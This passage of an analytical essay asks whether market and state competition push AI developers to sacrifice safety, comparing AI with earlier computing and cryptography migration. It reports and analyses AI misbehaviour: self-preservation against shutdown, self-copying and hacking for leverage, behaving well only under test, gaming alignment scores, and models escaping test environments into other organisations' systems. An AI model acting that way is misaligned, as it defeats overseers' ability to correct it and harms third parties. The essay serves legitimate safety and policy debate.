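Relaxing its rules does not seem to be the only reason Anthropic succeeded. In December 2025, before it removed its promise to pause, the company was reportedly preparing to go public, so investors already thought highly of it under the old policy. The safeguards it had introduced by then had evidently not stopped it from competing.

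But the old policy might have slowed Anthropic down later in 2026. One of its triggers was a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, the trigger is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By September, Claude was reportedly responsible for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. In November, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures don't prove that a model had reached the old trigger, but they suggest that the trigger could have mattered.

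Anthropic's example therefore shows that a company can make moderate sacrifices for safety and still lead. We can't tell from it whether a company could keep a promise to stop and still lead, because Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it.

### Do customers reward safer models?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made models better behaved, because companies that want to release models quickly also need to find their flaws quickly. His main example is Petri, a tool in which one AI plays out long, realistic situations with the model under test and tries to provoke lies, flattery or sabotage. Another AI then scores the results. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says Petri gave his team its first alignment score to work on improving.

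Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while the models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, though Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting mistakes. On this view, stopping development would also stop the learning that makes later systems safer.

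Customers have good reason to want this kind of alignment, because a business that lets an agent handle its email or write its software loses money when the agent lies about having finished a job. The business can easily change suppliers, so a developer whose agents cheat should lose sales. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top" (iAfrica). Developers also copy one another's safety policies. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023.

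Rinehart shows that competition coincided with better scores, but not that it caused them. xAI faced the same competitors and did not improve in the same way. Public criticism, new laws and the beliefs of the companies' researchers could also have contributed. A score is also less reliable once developers train models to improve it. A model can learn to pass an alignment test without becoming trustworthy, just as it can learn to pass a programming test without fixing the program. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

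In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts part of Rinehart's argument. He regards safety as one of an AI's capabilities, and expects people to pay more for it as they use AI for more important work. But he thinks markets and institutions adapt too slowly for this demand to be enough. Airlines and passengers have always had strong reasons to want safe flights, yet it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by about 99%. AI may develop much faster than aviation did, and it can go wrong in many more ways.

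Customers also can learn little about a company's risk of causing a catastrophe before one happens. If a company's models have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the company has a 99% chance of getting through ten years with the same record as a perfectly safe competitor. Most of the victims of a catastrophe would not be its customers. An ordinary customer notices a filter against biological weapons only when it blocks a harmless question. Sales therefore give a company very little reason to keep such a filter, though they do give it a reason to reduce cheating.

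Rinehart himself says that nothing guarantees the trend of 2025 will continue as models become much more capable. Amodei does not want to rely on customers to reward caution, although his company would gain if they did. In his November essay he asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license. He also wants the authorities to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

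## Is AI enough like earlier computing for the comparison to hold?

The comparison with computing history is an argument by analogy, in three steps.

1. In earlier computing, cheaper unsafe designs arrived first, kept their lead and did serious harm before anyone made them safe.
2. AI shares the features that caused this.
3. So cheaper unsafe AI will probably do the same.

History only partly supports the first step. Multics reached users before Unix, for example, and much of what delayed the careful designs had little to do with safety. But even a perfect historical record would prove nothing about AI without the second step. AI has to share the conditions that helped less safe designs win, beyond being software made by companies in a hurry. There were four such conditions: people could tolerate the harm while engineers slowly dealt with it, users found it expensive to switch, hardly anyone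 could insist on safety, and early products had an advantage.

Not every difference between AI and earlier computing weakens the claim that safer designs lose to cheaper unsafe ones. Insecure computers survived because the harm they did was tolerable, which also gave people decades to repair them. If an AI did intolerable harm, people might reject it sooner, or they might never get the chance to reject it.

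### Would there be time for repairs?

Engineers have been improving email security for forty years, and people have kept using email despite heavy losses to fraud. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that people might not get time to fix a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) if its goals were wrong. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into important systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it on. It would also have a reason to behave well in tests. People could stop it only before it became superintelligent, when they might have no evidence that anything was wrong.

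Nobody has seen an AI do all of this. Rendall and colleagues cite current systems that knowingly break rules to earn a higher score, and some that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such an AI might fail to gain power.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for separate evidence at each step between a fault and a permanent catastrophe. The fault must affect the real world, its effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, the result must threaten civilisation, and the survivors must be unable to recover. They give no probabilities, but if each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, about 3% of faults would end in permanent catastrophe. At 90% a step, about 59%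 would. Much of the disagreement about repair is over whether one very capable system would make all the steps likely at once.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The fault had real-world effects but did not become a wider disaster.

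### Does slow adoption give people time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to have much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. A new AI method may appear suddenly, but it won't make much difference until companies turn it into products and people change how they work. With electricity this took decades. They think the benefits and risks come mainly from use, so slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes.

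Their evidence is strongest for uses where mistakes are serious. They had listed about 50 ways organisations use software to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models are hard to test. A hospital tool from the software company Epic was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

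On this view, an AI that behaves dangerously would fail early. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor regard an AI that hides its faults as an engineering problem, which builders can tackle by examining its internals and using other AI to detect deception.

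The argument is convincing for medicine and driving, but less so for AI research. AI companies have adopted their own products quickly, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A hospital's caution also can't protect against a model that hasn't been released, and models have already caused trouble before release. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

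Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. *The technology bucket error*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the reasonable reply that someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of turning out wonderfully may still find a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, because it would be hard to reverse course.

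Their main defence against a misaligned AI is to strengthen the systems it might attack. How much that helps depends on how quickly people can do it.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which let strangers exchange secret messages and prove who they are. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published its first three "post-quantum" standards, which should resist such a machine. NIST warns that deploying new algorithms across the whole technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. A smaller change, from the Triple DES cipher to its successor AES, took 23 years, according to a NIST figure cited by Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with the post-quantum switch.

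AI has made the switch to post-quantum cryptography more urgent. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive US government systems to switch faster. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, as DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* reports.

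Some systems already in use have changed quickly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, says 73% of the human traffic on its network already has post-quantum protection. A few browser makers and network companies can update software for nearly everyone. Equipment is harder to change. Many devices contain a built-in check that their basic software is genuine, and owners may be unable to update that check after purchase. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists replacing such hardware among the steps the NSA wants. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives large organisations until 2035 to finish the transition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

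Even a repair that is finished before the first attack may be too late. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in order to read it later. An organisation will lose some secrets if

years its data must stay secret + years it needs to switch > years until someone can break the old method.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years and needs 7 years to switch to new encryption, and the old encryption can be broken after 12 years. The hospital finishes switching five years before anyone can break the old encryption. But an attacker who recorded its traffic before the switch can decrypt it in year 12 and read records that should have stayed secret for up to 15 more years.

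The new cryptographic standards may need replacing too. On 30 November Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of them. Experts think a practical attack is still very far off, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, but some advise organisations to build systems whose cryptography is easy to change again.

This is a favourable case for repair because governments and the largest technology companies agree on what to do, and the standards were ready before the weaknesses came to light. The cryptographer Matthew Green said in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new methods had already begun (quoted in Willison, 2026). But nobody has a comparable standard for safe AI that developers could switch to if the present design proved dangerous.

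People may also have less time to repair ordinary computers than they used to. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the same companies said AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had "accumulated for years". AI can now find flaws quickly. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown ones in the main operating systems and browsers, but people still have to install the fixes.

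### Can customers switch to a safer model?

Changing to another AI model is much easier than changing to another email system. Most customers reach a model over the internet, so a business that uses one to summarise documents can switch by changing a few lines of software and checking the results. Nobody else has to switch, because people can read the summaries without using the same model. There is also usually a close rival available. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

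There is little direct evidence of how much it costs to switch AI providers, though a dispute in 2026 could provide some. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Any contractor that relied on Anthropic's Claude would have had to find a replacement.

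Switching will probably become harder as customers hand more work to agents. An agent may have years of notes about its user, access to dozens of accounts, and procedures that its owner has tested with only one model. Suppose switching to a safer model costs a business $20,000 and saves it $50,000 a year by reducing mistakes. The switch pays for itself in about five months. If the business must also retest 200 automated procedures at $1,000 each, switching costs $220,000 and takes more than four years to pay for itself, by which time both models will be obsolete. Network effects could also appear if agents from one company worked better with each other than with a rival's.

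In the extreme case, people might depend on AI so heavily that they could no longer take decisions back from it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent human disempowerment, and it need not begin with a disaster. This lock-in would be much deeper than any in the history of email or keyboards.

Easy switching between companies is also of limited use, because the leading models are all built with deep learning. A customer who switches may get a better-behaved model but not a different kind of design. If the fault lay in deep learning itself, customers would have no alternative to switch to, and the industry's existing chips, data centres and expertise would make it harder to change to another design.

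AI has one clear advantage over old software. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for all customers at once or release it in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would initially give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Models that people download, such as Stable Diffusion, lack this advantage.

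### Who could insist on safety?

A few programmers could write an operating system in the 1970s, but training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it. A government that wants to impose safety rules therefore has fewer developers to regulate. This advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligent AI on widely available hardware.

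Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can end a race to cut safety by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Their examples are factory fires, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. They admit it has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's product caused a particular harm. AI will probably include both kinds of case, since a crash has an obvious victim and culprit but a slow loss of human control might not.

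The main American effort so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of protection:

- controls on what its models can do, including measures to prevent unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

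On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Makers of early operating systems never faced this much attention from a president, but the AI accord's commitments are weak. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they are voluntary, with no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for security evaluations under the Common Criteria. Audits under the accord might still catch careless mistakes, but they are less likely to stop a company that has decided to take a risk.

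### Rivalry between states

Governments fear that AI safety rules would help a rival country, which gives them a reason to hold back that matters much less for boilers or email. Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google* reports that in May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on government reviews of new models, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The order he signed in June asked companies to allow up to 30 days for a voluntary review. The earlier version had allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

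Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The other side might win. Fear of falling behind might lead to war, perhaps through an attack on a rival's data centres or a hasty decision to let AI control nuclear weapons. Both countries might also lose control of the AI, because haste leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on that research harder.

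They also make the arrival claim in its plainest form, that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, but they support it with a single unpublished paper. Experiments on current models suggest that the disadvantage of building safely varies a great deal with the method. The claim may still hold for superintelligent AI, because nobody knows how to make it safe and a careful developer would have to wait until someone does.

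Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want the United States to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and American leaders would choose to use the lead that way. Abiri doubts that the lead would last long enough to be worth the sacrifice, because AI capabilities spread within months.

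It isn't clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has itself let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips. But they warn that China may start to race if it believes the United States is doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for states to compete by cutting safety, because a country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a faulty AI system in a hospital, but not an AI that spreads across borders. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

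### Is AI development a race at all?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that asking who won a technology usually makes little sense. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, but neither made his country permanently dominant, and all developed countries now have electricity and cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country that is two years behind still has AI that is only slightly worse.

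Alexander makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. But then its builders would have no time to correct one version before the next appeared, and he thinks they would probably lose control of it. So people who want to skip safety in order to win face a dilemma, because coming second is not a disaster if AI is a normal technology, and winning carelessly probably is one if AI improves that fast. He would still want developers who knew how to make AI safe to build it before those who did not care.

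Critics reply that a temporary lead can matter a great deal. The United States led the world in making cars for decades, and its army had plenty of trucks in the Second World War while Germany's still depended heavily on horses. But Germany was also short of oil and had less industry, so the example does not show that an early lead in car technology mattered much.

Alexander's dilemma also leaves out a middle possibility. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and its AI makes research five times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, it will make progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. That might be enough for a lasting advantage and still leave some time for testing.

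Alexander's argument is much stronger against a race between countries than against a race between companies. He himself says that Edison, Ford and Bill Gates made fortunes, and the hope of doing the same gives a company enough reason to hurry. It can cut back on safety to win customers this year even if it will lose its lead by next year.

### What the differences do to the claim

The best historical evidence for lock-in comes from systems like email, where people had to switch together. AI customers don't have to, so computing history is least useful for lock-in, the part of the claim it supports best. Old computers did nothing to stop people from fixing them, so their history is not evidence of whether people could fix a superintelligent AI that resisted. In the table, "stronger" means that a difference between AI and earlier computing makes that part of the claim more likely for AI than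 history alone would suggest.

| Difference from earlier computing | Arrival | Lock-in | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI might resist correction | No direct effect | Stronger, because it would also resist replacement | Much stronger, if such an AI is possible |
| Regulated users adopt AI slowly, though AI companies do not | Weaker in medicine and driving | Weaker in the same uses | Weaker in the same uses |
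| Customers can easily change supplier | Little effect | Weaker for each company, but not for deep learning as a whole | Slightly weaker, because unsafe models can lose customers |
| Developers can update the models they host | Little effect | Little effect | Weaker, except for downloaded models |
| Only a few companies can build the leading models | Weaker, if governments set binding rules | Little effect | Weaker, on the same condition |
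| States fear falling behind | Stronger | Little effect | Stronger, because governments hesitate to intervene |
| A country that comes second can usually catch up | Weaker for states, but not for companies | Weaker, unless AI greatly speeds up AI research | Little effect |
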